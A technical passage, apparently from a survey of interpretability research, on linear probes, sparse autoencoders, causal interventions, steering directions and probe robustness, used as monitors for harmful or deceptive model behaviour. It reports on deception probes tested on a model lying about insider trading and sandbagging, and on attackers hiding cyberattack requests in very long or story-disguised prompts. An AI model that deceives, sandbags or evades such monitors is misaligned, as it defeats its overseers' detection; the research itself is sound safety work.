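Suppose that in the training data feature 1 sometimes occurs with feature 2, and feature 2 with feature 3, but feature 1 never occurs with feature 3. The score z₁ − z₃ is a perfect probe for feature 1 on this data, because it is positive whenever the feature is present and zero or negative whenever it is absent. On a new input with z₁ = 1 and z₃ = 3, the score is −2 and the probe misses the feature. No linear probe works for all pairs at all strengths. A method that looks for the sparsest explanation can still find the feature, because z₁ = 1 and z₃ = 3 is the only combination of at most two features that produces this activation.

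Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, use this difference to argue that a network can encode concepts linearly without making them linearly readable. If there are d features and k are active at once, nonlinear recovery requires on the order of k ln(d/k) dimensions, while linear recovery requires on the order of (k²/ln k) ln(d/k). For a million features with 100 active, this comes to about 920 and 20,000 dimensions. A typical transformer has 4,096, which falls between the two. These estimates are rough because they leave out constant factors. They also apply to recovering every feature, whereas a monitor for harmful requests needs only one, which might be well separated from the rest.

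### Do sparse autoencoders find concepts better?

The theory of sparse features in superposition is the main motivation for sparse autoencoders. Their encoder computes feature strengths z from an activation h, and their decoder rebuilds the activation from these:

z = ReLU(Vh + b), ĥ = Wz + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training makes ĥ close to h while keeping z sparse. The columns of W are the dictionary, one direction per feature. If these features matched the ones the network uses, a classifier that reads a few of them should avoid the interference that affects a linear probe and generalize better to new data.

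So far, plain linear probes have usually done better. Kantamneni and colleagues compared them with sparse autoencoders in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). According to Barin-Pacela and colleagues' summary, linear probes on the raw activations did better, including on yes-or-no classification of data unlike the training data.

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, ran a more controlled comparison. They generated about 382,000 sentences with labels for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, then trained several types of sparse autoencoder on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. For each concept, they picked the single feature whose strength correlated best with the label and compared it with the score of a logistic regression probe. The probe's score correlated better with the label, generally by a wide margin.

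Mueller and colleagues also made pairs of concepts, such as positive sentiment and science, occur together in the training data to see which methods would confuse the two. The probes kept their lead up to a correlation of 0.9. One type of autoencoder, which learns from differences between pairs of inputs, scored lower, but its results stayed steady even when the two concepts always occurred together. The researchers conclude that someone who already knows which concept to look for should use a supervised method.

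A classifier with access to all the autoencoders' features recovered each concept almost perfectly, so the autoencoders had retained the concepts. However, the classifier generally needed about 10 features per concept. Most individual features responded to only one concept, so the main problem was concepts being spread over several features rather than features mixing concepts.

A feature that detects one concept cleanly can still change several when used for steering. Mueller and colleagues increased the best feature for each concept and measured the effect on every concept. They define a feature's selectivity as the size of its effect on its own concept divided by the sum of its effects on the others. Average selectivity was between 0.25 and 0.84, depending on the autoencoder and the model, so on average the side effects added up to more than the intended effect. Interference between features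 doesn't explain this, because steering two features at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, with an R² of at least 0.98.

### Failures on new combinations

Barin-Pacela and colleagues don't take the poor results of sparse autoencoders as evidence against superposition. An autoencoder's encoder applies one fixed formula to every activation, and it learns that formula from the combinations of features in its training data. Sparse coding, an older method, instead solves a separate problem for each activation h. It looks for the strengths z that minimize

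½‖h − Wz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalizes a poor reconstruction. The second, λ times the sum of the absolute strengths, penalizes solutions with many active features. An algorithm such as FISTA starts with z at zero and improves it step by step. The method uses the dictionary W but no information about which features tend to occur together, so unfamiliar combinations are no harder to recover than familiar ones.

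To test this, they generated synthetic data and held out some combinations of features from training, much as in the example with three features. Sparse autoencoders failed on the held-out combinations, and more training data didn't help. FISTA with the true dictionary recovered the features almost perfectly at every scale they tried. The task is therefore solvable with the true dictionary, but nobody has that dictionary for a language model.

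The paper's two versions differ on the main source of error. According to the version in the proceedings of an August 2026 conference, the largest source is the one-pass encoder, and coding each example separately helps substantially even with a dictionary that an autoencoder learned. According to the preprint, the main problem is the dictionary. Its directions are substantially wrong, and coding each example separately with FISTA doesn't close the gap. Both findings could be true if per-example coding closes only part of the gap. Developers could keep their existing autoencoders and change how they use them if the encoder is the main problem, but they would need better ways to learn a dictionary if the dictionary is. In the preprint, both methods tested for this failed when the number of features grew large.

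The preprint also includes tests on real language models. On Pythia-70M, per-example coding with a learned dictionary was the only unsupervised method to beat probes on raw activations. This is the clearest case of sparse-feature theory improving detection, but Pythia-70M is a very small model. On Gemma-2-2B, the same method beat a standard type of sparse autoencoder on all eight datasets, but that result doesn't show that it beats plain probes. Per-example coding also takes far more computation than a linear probe, because it solves an optimization problem for every activation instead of computing a single dot product, and this matters for a monitor that has to run on every token.

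### Deriving whole methods from symmetries

Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, want to derive entire interpretability methods from first principles. Like Lee and Kondor, they start from symmetries, but theirs describe what a user can understand instead of which coordinates a network happens to use. For a user with a fixed vocabulary and limited time, they propose three premises:

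- The model and the user agree on what each concept means.
- The model's output depends only on those concepts.
- The model combines the concepts in ways that are simple enough for the user to follow.

They turn each premise into a testable condition. The first condition is that the model's score for a concept must rise when an input changes in a way that the user judges to increase that concept. For example, enlarging an apple in a picture must raise the score for "size". How much it rises doesn't matter, because units are a matter of convention. Applied to a probe, this would test ranking, as AUROC does, but across controlled changes to one input instead of across separate examples.

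A developer can use the conditions in two ways. One is to penalize violations in the training loss, which works with any architecture but doesn't guarantee that the model will meet the conditions. The other is to design the architecture so that it can't violate them, even on unfamiliar inputs. For a different kind of user, the same procedure would start from different premises and lead to different methods.

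Barbiero and colleagues tested the theory on existing vision-language models, where they examined the meaning of concepts, and on existing large language models, where they examined whether predictions depend on concepts. They also built language models that satisfy the conditions by design, and report that these perform as well as comparable ordinary models. This is evidence against the common view that making a model interpretable necessarily reduces its accuracy. But the result comes from models designed to be interpretable, so it doesn't show whether the theory would produce a better probe for an existing model.

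## Does the model use the direction that a probe reads?

A probe can accurately detect a property that the model doesn't use. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with block letters thrown into a pond. With good enough instruments, someone could work out from the ripples which word the letters spelled, but the pond doesn't use that information. To test whether a model uses a property, researchers need to intervene on its activations.

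### Ways to intervene

The simplest intervention is ablation, which switches off some neurons or removes a direction from the activation. If w has length 1, replacing h with h − (w·h)w makes the score w·h zero for every input. If the model then behaves as before, its behavior probably didn't depend on that direction.

Steering adds a multiple of a direction w to the activation h, giving h + αw. A large enough change in almost any direction will alter the output, so a fair test compares the probe's direction with a random one that disturbs the model equally. Developers also use steering to control models, for example by adding a direction that makes refusals more likely.

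An interchange intervention replaces part of the activation with the value that part takes on a different input. This lets researchers test a detailed hypothesis about what the network computes. The theory behind such tests is called causal abstraction.

### Causal abstraction in steps

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate the theory with a task about two pairs of objects. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or both pairs differ, and "no" otherwise. One algorithm for this task checks whether the left pair matches, checks whether the right pair matches, and compares the two results. To test whether a network implements it, researchers do the following:

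1. Pick a base input and a source input. For example, the base might be two circles and two stars, and the source might begin with a circle and a square.
2. Work out what the algorithm predicts. On the source, "the left pair matches" is false. Putting this value into the run on the base changes the algorithm's answer from "yes" to "no", because the right pair still matches.
3. Make the same swap in the network. Run it on both inputs, and replace the part of the base activation that supposedly stores "the left pair matches" with the same part of the source activation.
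4. Check whether the network now answers "no" too.
5. Repeat this for many pairs of inputs. The share of correct predictions is the interchange intervention accuracy.

Networks rarely have separate neurons for such a variable. Distributed alignment search therefore trains an *alignment map* φ, an invertible function that rewrites the activation in new coordinates. Researchers swap some of these coordinates and convert the result back with φ⁻¹. Gradient descent adjusts φ until the network's answers after the swaps match the algorithm's. Geiger and others had earlier applied this to a small network trained on the pairs task. They found a rotation that produced matching answers, although no set of individual neurons did. Under a rotation, each new coordinate is the activation's component along some direction, so a successful swap seems to show that the network uses that direction in the way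 the algorithm describes.

### With an unrestricted map, almost anything fits

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this test is empty if φ can be any invertible function. For any network and any algorithm that solves the same task, some φ gives a perfect match. The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
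- Every layer gives different inputs different activations.
- In every layer, some activation produces each possible output.
- The network has enough room for the algorithm's variables, in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the activation identifies the input, so a complicated enough map can compute the algorithm's answer and output an activation that produces it. The map then performs the computation that researchers attribute to the network.

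The experiments also include networks that can't do the task, which the theorem doesn't cover. In one task, a language model has to complete sentences like "Ann and Ben met, and Ben gave a book to" with the right name. The algorithm first determines the order of the names. Nonlinear maps reached 100% accuracy on language models with random weights. Pythia-410M starts to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every stage of training. Rotations came close to that accuracy only at the end of training.

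A probe powerful enough to compute the answer itself has the same problem. Allowing only linear maps seems a sensible remedy, since the accuracy of rotations roughly followed the model's own, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify the restriction formally. It assumes that the network encodes the variable linearly, which is often what researchers want to find out.

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but reply that a good explanation must predict what happens on new inputs as well as match an algorithm. For example, a child who solves the pairs task with shapes and faces by using the general algorithm should also solve it with arrows, provided they can tell up from down. The experiments on names support this reply, because the nonlinear map failed when the test sentences contained names that were absent from the training sentences. Geiger and colleagues also stress that such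 maps can be hard to find, but this was true of only one of the three algorithms that Sutter and colleagues tried on the pairs task. For the other two, nonlinear maps were nearly perfect in every layer.

The reply gives researchers a test they can run, but it doesn't settle how different the new inputs have to be. An ordinary test set isn't enough, because the nonlinear maps worked on held-out sentences like the ones they were trained on.

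### Linear maps can mislead too

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a linear map can make a model appear to use a direction. The map links a direction that separates the inputs with an unrelated direction that changes the output.

In a simplified version of their example, an activation has two entries, g and n. The value of g is 1 if the subject of a sentence is a woman and −1 if it is a man, and nothing later in the network depends on g. The value of n controls the verb, which is plural if n is positive. All the subjects are singular, so n is always −1.

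An invertible linear map can change the activation's coordinates from (g, n) to (g, g − n). The sentence about a man becomes (−1, 0) and the sentence about a woman becomes (1, 2). Swapping the woman's first coordinate into the man's sentence gives (1, 0). Converting back gives g = 1 and n = 1, so the verb becomes plural. The map caused this effect, because changing g while keeping g − n fixed also changes n. A researcher might wrongly conclude from the swap that the network uses gender to choose between singular and plural verbs.

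The result about gender is implausible, but the paper includes a more plausible case. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and earlier researchers had suggested that it might store whether to carry a one. If so, swapping "no carry" into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations alone couldn't produce this change reliably, but a slightly more flexible map did so by also applying a linear transformation to two of the rotated coordinates.

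However, one direction in this two-dimensional space separated sums with a carry from those without, and a perpendicular direction changed the answer by ten. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, which Pythia-1B does perform, the two directions could line up. Removing the space from Llama's activations lowered its accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random spaces of the same size left it at about 99.1%. So the space is enough to control the answer, but there is strong evidence that the model hardly needs it for addition. This isn't proof, because models can sometimes compensate for a part that researchers remove.

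### Which evidence supports which claim?

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in the position paper *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that researchers often make claims stronger than their evidence supports. They sort claims with a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which distinguishes associations, effects of interventions, and counterfactuals about a single case. The table applies this scheme to refusal.

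| Evidence | What it supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts refusal from a layer's activations | Refusal is decodable from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | Intervening here affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or the change will work against new jailbreaks |
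| For one jailbroken prompt, a particular change would have led to refusal | The change would have caused refusal in that run | The same change works for other prompts |

A probe can't show that changing the direction would change the model's behavior, because other explanations fit the same data. For example, an earlier layer might detect violent vocabulary, which affects both the activations that the probe reads and, by a separate route, the model's refusal. An intervention on the probed layer can rule this explanation out.

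Researchers can test how a change to a model's activations affects its output by running the same prompt with and without the change. Joshi and colleagues, who consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled data, therefore seem too pessimistic about claims of this kind. Researchers can't easily verify that the change affected only the intended concept, though, and the example with gender and verbs shows how it can affect others.

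### The causal inner product

Even when a model does use a property, the best direction for detecting it may be the wrong one for changing it. A probe turns an activation into a score, while a steering vector is a change in the activation. Park and colleagues tried to connect the two. As Lee and colleagues summarize their work, they separate three versions of the linear representation hypothesis for concepts with paired words, such as "king" and "queen":

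- The differences between the words in all the pairs lie in a shared subspace.
- A linear probe can measure the concept.
- Adding a steering vector can change the concept.

Park and colleagues show that an inner product they call the causal inner product unifies all three. An inner product defines lengths and angles, and has the form ⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀMb for some symmetric matrix M. The ordinary dot product is the case where M is the identity. If v is a steering vector, then ⟨v, h⟩ = (Mv)·h, which is the score of a probe with weights Mv. So a single concept vector v can be used for both steering and probing, but in ordinary coordinates the steering vector is v and the probe's weights are Mv.

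As part of their evidence, Park and colleagues report that concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, are perpendicular under their inner product. But random vectors are nearly perpendicular in such large spaces anyway. Lee and colleagues also cite the objection that *whitening* can make random vectors nearly perpendicular even when they weren't before. Whitening is a change of coordinates that removes correlations and gives every direction the same variance. For example, take random vectors with 100 entries, where the first entry has a standard deviation of 100 and the others have a standard deviation of 1. Most pairs point along nearly the same line, with a cosine similarity close to 1 or −1. After whitening, a typical cosine is only about 0.1 in size, although the vectors still don't represent any concepts.

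These objections weaken the evidence for this particular inner product, but a probe and a steering vector for the same concept can still differ.

### Why the best detector differs from the mean difference

Sadeghi and Becker study this difference with a family of directions that runs from the Fisher discriminant to the mean difference. Let Δμ be the mean difference and S the within-class covariance matrix. A good probe direction w makes the gap between the class averages, w·Δμ, large compared with the scatter within each class, which has variance wᵀSw. The family follows in three steps:

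1. Hold wᵀSw fixed and make w·Δμ as large as possible. At the maximum, the gradients of the two expressions, 2Sw and Δμ, must be parallel. Therefore w is proportional to S⁻¹Δμ, the Fisher discriminant.
2. With fewer examples than dimensions, S has no inverse. To get around this, hold wᵀSw + λ‖w‖² fixed instead, for some λ > 0.
3. The same argument now gives w = (S + λI)⁻¹Δμ, up to length. The inverse always exists.

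When λ is very large, S hardly matters and w points along Δμ. When λ is close to zero and S has an inverse, w is close to the Fisher discriminant.

For example, let S = diag(1, 9) and Δμ = (1, 1). The class averages differ by 1 in both entries, but the second entry varies much more within each class. The formula gives a direction proportional to (9 + λ, 1 + λ). The table assumes Gaussian classes with the same covariance.

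| λ | Direction | AUROC | Cosine similarity with Δμ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (9, 1) | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| 5 | (7, 3) | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| 50 | (59, 51) | 0.68 | 0.997 |
| Infinite | (1, 1) | 0.67 | 1 |

The best detector, (9, 1), gives the second entry little weight because that entry is noisy. Turning a typical negative example into a typical positive one means adding Δμ = (1, 1), but a push along (9, 1) changes the second entry only one-ninth as much as the first. If only the component of a push along Δμ affects the model's behaviour, a push along (9, 1) has 78% of the effect of an equally long push along (1, 1).

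### Probing and steering in three models

Sadeghi and Becker tested the family on LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, using true and false answers to questions and positive and negative reviews. For truthfulness, they measured how much steering raised the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to the best false one. For sentiment, they measured the log-odds of positive against negative words after an unfinished sentence about the experience.

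A direction could appear to steer better just because it disturbs the model more. The researchers therefore measured how much each push changed the model's next-token predictions on 200 neutral sentences, using the average KL divergence, and compared all the directions at the same KL divergence.

In the table, τ is the average within-class variance per entry, which would be 5 in the example above. The ranges contain the directions that did best or were within one standard error of the best. The last two columns give the steering effect at λ = τ as a percentage of the mean difference's effect. In the main runs, the probe and the steering experiment used somewhat different texts, so the last column is from a control with matched texts.

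| Concept | Model | Best λ for probing | Best λ for steering | Effect at τ | Effect at τ, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | LLaMA | τ to 3τ | 316τ | 21% | 29% |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | τ | 100τ to 316τ | 25% | 19% |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.3τ to τ | 32τ | 64% | 130% |
| Sentiment | LLaMA | 3τ | 32τ | 76% | 22% |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 3τ | 32τ | 79% | 34% |
| Sentiment | Gemma | τ | 10τ to 32τ | 100% | 54% |

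In every row, the best direction for steering is closer to the mean difference than the best direction for probing is. The best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference, so the best steering direction can be a fairly poor detector.

It is less clear how much the choice of direction matters for steering. For sentiment, directions between the two ends steered 27–56% more strongly than the mean difference in the main runs. With matched texts, this advantage disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and shrank to 31% in Qwen. The 130% figure for Gemma is mainly due to the mean difference steering less strongly, since its effect fell by about two-thirds when the researchers removed an instruction from the prompt.

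They also repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, which gives 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. In 59 of them, directions nearer the mean difference steered the model better. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of LLaMA, where the mean difference barely steered the model. The 60 combinations share three models and two datasets, so they aren't independent confirmations, but they do show that the result doesn't depend on the choice of a single layer.

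The explanation from the toy example holds up fairly well. Sadeghi and Becker assumed that only the component of a push along the mean difference matters, and predicted each direction's steering effect from its angle to the mean difference and its side effect. Their predictions correctly located the best steering directions in all six cases but underestimated some effects, especially in Gemma.

### Reusing a probe as a steering vector

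For truthfulness in the main runs, steering with a probe's weights instead of the mean difference would have lost between about a third and four-fifths of the effect. Developers who already have a probe can compute the mean difference with almost no extra work, from the labelled activations that trained the probe. They can then compare the two directions at the same level of side effects. They should repeat the comparison for each concept and each new model, especially since the two kinds of direction also transfer differently between models.

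If steering along a probe's weights has little effect, the model may still use the property the probe detects, because the probe may have left out directions that are noisy but matter for behaviour. A researcher should also try steering along the difference between the class means before concluding that the model doesn't use the property.

These results cover few concepts, and the directions came from a formula rather than from logistic regression, which can give different weights when data is limited. Steering changed likelihoods, which doesn't always change a model's answer.

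The test of a third concept, whether the model can answer a factual question, did involve actual answers, and the gap between the two directions was smaller. Among questions on which LLaMA had been wrong and inconsistent, steering towards "unknown" raised the share it declined to answer by 44 percentage points with the mean difference and by 32 points with the probe's direction. In Qwen and Gemma, the two directions were about equally effective.

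Developers can also combine the two directions, using the probe to choose when to steer and the mean difference to steer. In Qwen, steering only the questions that the probe flagged kept 84% of the extra abstentions on such errors and reduced the share of correct answers lost from 3% to 0.8%. In LLaMA, it kept only 65%. Flagging questions by the model's uncertainty about its first answer token, which requires no probe, kept 90% in LLaMA but lost somewhat more correct answers.

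## How are probes built to withstand a change of data?

Testing a probe on held-out examples measures its accuracy only on data like its training data. A probe is robust to a change of data if it stays accurate when the data changes in a specified way, for example when prompts get much longer or when harmful requests stop coming with role-play. The training examples alone can't show that a probe is robust, because two probes can fit them equally well and then disagree on new data. The designer has to add something, such as labels for the context of each example, some examples of the new data, or an assumption about where in a text the evidence will be.

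### CARE: a shared direction plus corrections

Karlekar and colleagues use training examples labeled by context, which they call an *environment*. An environment could be a prompt style, a source dataset or the social group that a text is about. Each example has an activation h, a concept label y and an environment label z.

Even a probe that avoids spurious cues such as role-play can fail if the network encodes harm differently in each environment. Suppose harm moves the activation by (1, 2) in direct requests and by (1, −2) in role-play. The second entry carries information about harm in both environments, but its sign flips between them, so a probe with one direction for both cannot use it.

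Their method, CARE (Context-Aided Representation Extraction), keeps both kinds of information. It learns a shared direction w₀ and, for each environment, a residual r_z. All of these vectors have length 1, and each residual is perpendicular to w₀. The combined score is

c = w₀·h + r_z·h + b

In the example, w₀ is (1, 0), and the residuals are (0, 1) for direct requests and (0, −1) for role-play. In both environments, harm raises the combined score by 3 and the shared part alone by 1. With the wrong residual, harm would lower the combined score by 1. Users can apply the combined score when they know a new input's environment, and otherwise the shared score, which is w₀·h plus its own constant.

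Training minimizes a weighted sum of two losses and, optionally, a penalty. The joint loss is the cross-entropy of the combined score, averaged over environments. The environment loss is the cross-entropy of the residual's score alone, which keeps the residuals from becoming uninformative. The penalty pushes the shared score to work equally well everywhere. If L_z is the shared score's loss in environment z, the three options are:

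- V-REx: the variance of L_z across environments.
- IRM: the average of (dL_z/dη)² at η = 1, where η is a number that multiplies the shared score.
- GroupDRO: the largest L_z minus the average L_z.

Karlekar and colleagues motivate the form of CARE with a proof that its two losses can recover the true directions exactly, given unlimited data and strong assumptions. The noise must be Gaussian and equal in all directions. The environment-specific parts must be perpendicular to the shared part, longer than it and equal in length to each other, and they must cancel out in some weighted average. The proof also requires positive weights on both losses and no penalty. The researchers chose the ten versions in their main experiments by tuning on validation data, and none meets both of these last two conditions. Six give the environment loss zero weight, another gives the joint loss zero weight, and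 the other three include a penalty.

### What the tests of CARE found

The tests cover three concepts and four models. For subject–verb agreement, the probe detects whether a subject is singular or plural, and the environments are simple phrases and phrases with a relative clause ("The grandfather that the father visits"). For refusal, the probe detects harmful requests, and the environments are direct and adversarial prompts. In both tasks, the environment matched the label in 95% of training examples and in 5% of examples in the hardest test. For toxicity, the environments are eight social groups, one of which made up 65% of the training data. The test below has equal shares of all eight.

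The table shows accuracy in percent. "Best invariance probe" is the most accurate of three single-direction probes trained with IRM, V-REx or GroupDRO.

| Task | Model and layer | Mean difference | Logistic regression | Best invariance probe | CARE, shared | CARE, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | GPT-2, 10 | 6.0 | 19.2 | 22.3 | 84.5 | 85.9 |
| Agreement | GPT-2, 11 | 6.0 | 31.3 | 41.5 | 82.6 | 84.1 |
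| Agreement | Gemma-2B, 10 | 6.0 | 9.2 | 10.9 | 68.5 | 12.8 |
| Agreement | Ministral-3B, 10 | 6.0 | 7.2 | 9.2 | 79.4 | 6.1 |
| Refusal | Gemma-2B, 10 | 44.0 | 46.5 | 47.5 | 81.5 | 43.4 |
| Refusal | Qwen2.5-7B, 10 | 24.0 | 33.6 | 33.2 | 44.5 | 42.0 |
| Refusal | Qwen2.5-7B, 15 | 22.7 | 37.2 | 40.8 | 51.5 | 47.3 |
| Toxicity | GPT-2, 9 | 59.2 | 62.7 | 60.3 | 61.5 | 68.0 |
| Toxicity | GPT-2, 11 | 54.2 | 63.0 | 58.3 | 70.2 | 71.2 |
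| Toxicity | Ministral-3B, 10 | 71.7 | 74.1 | 77.3 | 83.1 | 73.8 |

A probe that detected only relative clauses would be right about 5% of the time on this agreement test, and the mean difference scored almost exactly that. CARE's shared score beat all three simpler kinds of probe in nine of the ten rows, often by a lot, but in Qwen it was still no better than guessing.

The combined score failed badly on agreement in Gemma and Ministral. One likely reason is that 95% of the training examples in each environment have the same label, so a residual that classifies every example in its environment the same way is nearly always right in training. One of CARE's two scores was the most accurate in 28 of the 30 tests, which included milder shifts and no shift. But this count uses whichever score did better in each test, and someone who deploys a probe has to choose one beforehand.

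The invariance probes did little better than logistic regression because their penalties can be zero even for a probe that relies entirely on the shortcut. Such a probe would detect only relative clauses and give the matching label a probability of 95%. It would be wrong on 5% of examples in each environment, so its loss would be the same in both, and the V-REx and GroupDRO penalties would be zero. Its probabilities would also be correct in both, so the IRM penalty would be zero too. In this experiment the shortcut was the environment itself, and these penalties can detect a shortcut only if it works better in some environments than in others.

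It's less clear why CARE's shared score did so well. Karlekar and colleagues retrained CARE on agreement after flipping some of the environment labels at random. Even with half of them flipped, which leaves no information in the labels, accuracy on the hardest test fell only from 77.6% to 75.0% in Ministral and rose from 83.5% to 88.0% in GPT-2. They see this as a sign that the shared direction is stable. It also suggests that, on this task, most of CARE's advantage over logistic regression doesn't come from knowing the environments. It might come from fitting two perpendicular directions at once, or from fixing their lengths. Training CARE with random environment labels on the other tasks would help settle this.

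Environment labels mattered more in a semi-synthetic test, where the researchers planted a concept in noise taken from GPT-2's activations. Plain logistic regression matched the best version of CARE, at 99.7%, when both environments encoded the concept identically. When they encoded it in conflicting directions, no single direction exceeded 57.7%, while CARE's combined score reached 96.4%. A simpler two-step method, which fits a shared direction first and then the corrections, still reached 92.8%.

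The penalties had mixed effects within CARE. On validation data, GroupDRO raised the shared score's average accuracy by about 5 points and V-REx by about 3.5, while IRM lowered it by about 13. The validation data had the same correlations as the training data, so these results don't show whether the penalties help when the data changes.

CARE also did well on some new data. On five social groups that were not in the training data, the shared score had the highest average accuracy in all three toxicity settings. On 400 prompts from WildGuard, a separate safety dataset, it was 79.7% accurate in Gemma, compared with 66.5% for the best alternative. In Qwen, its lead was only 3 to 4 points.

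One of CARE's modes had the strongest steering effect in 19 of the 30 tests. The mean difference had the strongest effect in the other 11, even though it was usually a much worse detector.

### Removing the components that don't transfer

A designer can also keep a probe from using misleading features by removing them from its input. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, does this with principal components. These are perpendicular directions sorted by how much the activations vary along them.

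One study trained probes on one layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to detect deception, using 231 answers from role-play scenarios in which the model had an opportunity to lie. It then tested the probes on three other datasets. In the first two, the model plays a trader. In one of these it reports its insider trading, honestly or not, and in the other it has to confirm that it did none. In the third dataset, the model deliberately underperforms on some tasks (sandbagging).

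To find out whether any set of components would transfer, they ran a greedy search over the first 100:

1. Start with no components.
2. For each remaining component, add it to the set, train a probe on the role-play data, and measure its AUROC on labelled examples from the new dataset.
3. Keep the component that helps most.
4. Stop when none adds more than 0.001.

They then scored the resulting probe on other examples from the new dataset. The search kept 8 to 15 components on average. Because the search needs labels from the new data, the score shows what is possible rather than how well a probe would do on unlabelled data.

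Their second method needs no such labels. For each component, a language model reads the eight role-play examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest, describes how the two groups differ, and rates from 1 to 10 how useful the component would be for detecting deception elsewhere. The highest rating was a 6, given to components such as one that contrasts denying or deflecting with giving details. Another component got a 3 because it relied on surface cues such as an explicit "No". The researchers kept the 19 components that received a 6 in two separate runs.

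| Probe | Labels from the new data? | AUROC, insider trading report | AUROC, sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play data, full activation | No | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Role-play data, 19 components rated 6 | No | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Role-play data, greedy search | Yes, to choose components | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| New data, first 100 components | Yes, to train the probe | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The language model's choices closed 78% of the gap between the full activation and the greedy search on the trading reports, but only 25% on sandbagging. The other trading dataset provides little evidence, because the ordinary probe already reached 0.874 there.

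Simpler ways of choosing components failed. On the two harder datasets, the components with the most variance did far worse than the greedy choices. The components that the ordinary probe relied on most transferred no better than the full activation. Even the components that mattered most to a probe trained on the new data gave an AUROC below 0.5 on sandbagging. This can happen if a component separates honest from deceptive answers in both datasets but in opposite directions, because the probe being tested learns its weights from the role-play data.

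Yoo and Skapars conclude that robustness depends largely on choosing the right subspace, but their results don't point to one subspace for deception. In their list of selected components, the searches for the two insider-trading datasets have none in common. This may be partly chance, since several components can carry similar information and a greedy search picks only one of them. Both methods are empirical, and the evidence comes from one model and one training set.

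### A condition on the eigengap

Huang (2025), in *Spectral Identifiability for Interpretable Probe Geometry*, derives a condition that researchers can check before they trust a probe. The condition depends on the matrix Γ, the average of hhᵀ over all inputs, where h is the activation vector. The eigenvectors of Γ are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue is the average squared size of the activations along its direction. Suppose a probe reads only the k directions with the largest eigenvalues. The *eigengap* is the difference between the k-th eigenvalue and the next one. If the eigengap is small, another sample of the same data could put the directions in a different order, and the probe would read a different subspace.

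Let Δ be the largest error, over all directions, in the estimated average squared size. Huang's theorem has this bound on the angle θ between the true and estimated subspaces:

sin θ ≤ Δ / eigengap

The probe counts as stable if Δ is smaller than the eigengap. To estimate Δ, researchers can split their data in two, compute the matrix for each half, and take half the size of the difference. The number of examples they need grows with log d / eigengap², where d is the number of entries in an activation.

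The condition is too lenient by a factor of two. Suppose k = 1 and the two largest eigenvalues are 5 and 4, so the eigengap is 1. If the sample gives 4.4 and 4.6 for the same directions, Δ is 0.6, which is less than the eigengap, but the wrong direction comes first and the angle is 90 degrees. The standard form of the bound has 2Δ in place of Δ, so a safe rule is to require Δ to be less than half the eigengap.

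Huang tested the theory on synthetic data with 100 to 1,000 examples. All the angles stayed within the stated bound, probably because random errors are rarely as unfavorable as in this example. The probe became unreliable below about 500 examples. Clipping extreme values made the estimates more stable when the data had many of them.

Even with the corrected factor, the condition doesn't make a probe robust to a change of data. It limits only the error from having a small sample of one distribution, so a probe can pass and still depend on a spurious cue. It also needs no labels, so it can't show whether the chosen directions are related to the concept. This matters because, in the deception results, the components with the most variance were not the ones that transferred. Nobody seems to have tested the condition on a real language model yet.

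### Probes for very long prompts

The probes for Gemini had to work on prompts much longer than most of those they were trained on. Kramár and colleagues trained them to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, mostly using prompts of fewer than 10,000 tokens. Gemini accepts about a million tokens, and an attacker can put a short request before, after or in the middle of a huge amount of harmless code.

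A probe that averages its scores over all tokens misses such requests, as in the earlier example with 990 harmless tokens. An attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight, can handle longer inputs but has the same problem when they are long enough. Its weights are proportional to eˢ, where s is a learned relevance score, so every token gets some weight. If one harmful token's relevance score is 8 points higher than the rest, it gets about 3,000 times as much weight as each other token. That is 75% of the total weight among 1,000 other tokens, but only 0.3% among 900,000.

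Their MultiMax probe takes a maximum instead. A small neural network first turns each token's activation into a vector y_j. The probe has several heads, each with its own learned vector v_h, and its score is

f = Σ_h max_j (v_h · y_j)

Each head uses only its highest-scoring token, so harmless text can never lower the score but can raise it. If each harmless token had an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of setting off a false alarm, a prompt of 1,000 tokens would set one off about 1% of the time, and a prompt of 900,000 tokens almost always would.

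As a compromise, their rolling-means probe computes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten neighbouring tokens and takes the highest average, so a single odd token counts for less. The table shows error rates in percent. "Disguised attacks" are attacks that a language model rewrote as part of a story. The last column is a weighted average over nine test sets, in which false alarms on ordinary traffic count ten times as much as missed attacks.

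| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Disguised attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged | 99.13 | 0.5 | 47.56 | 6.18 |
| Attention | 87.88 | 0.0 | 43.39 | 3.53 |
| MultiMax | 0.4 | 7.76 | 44.78 | 5.35 |
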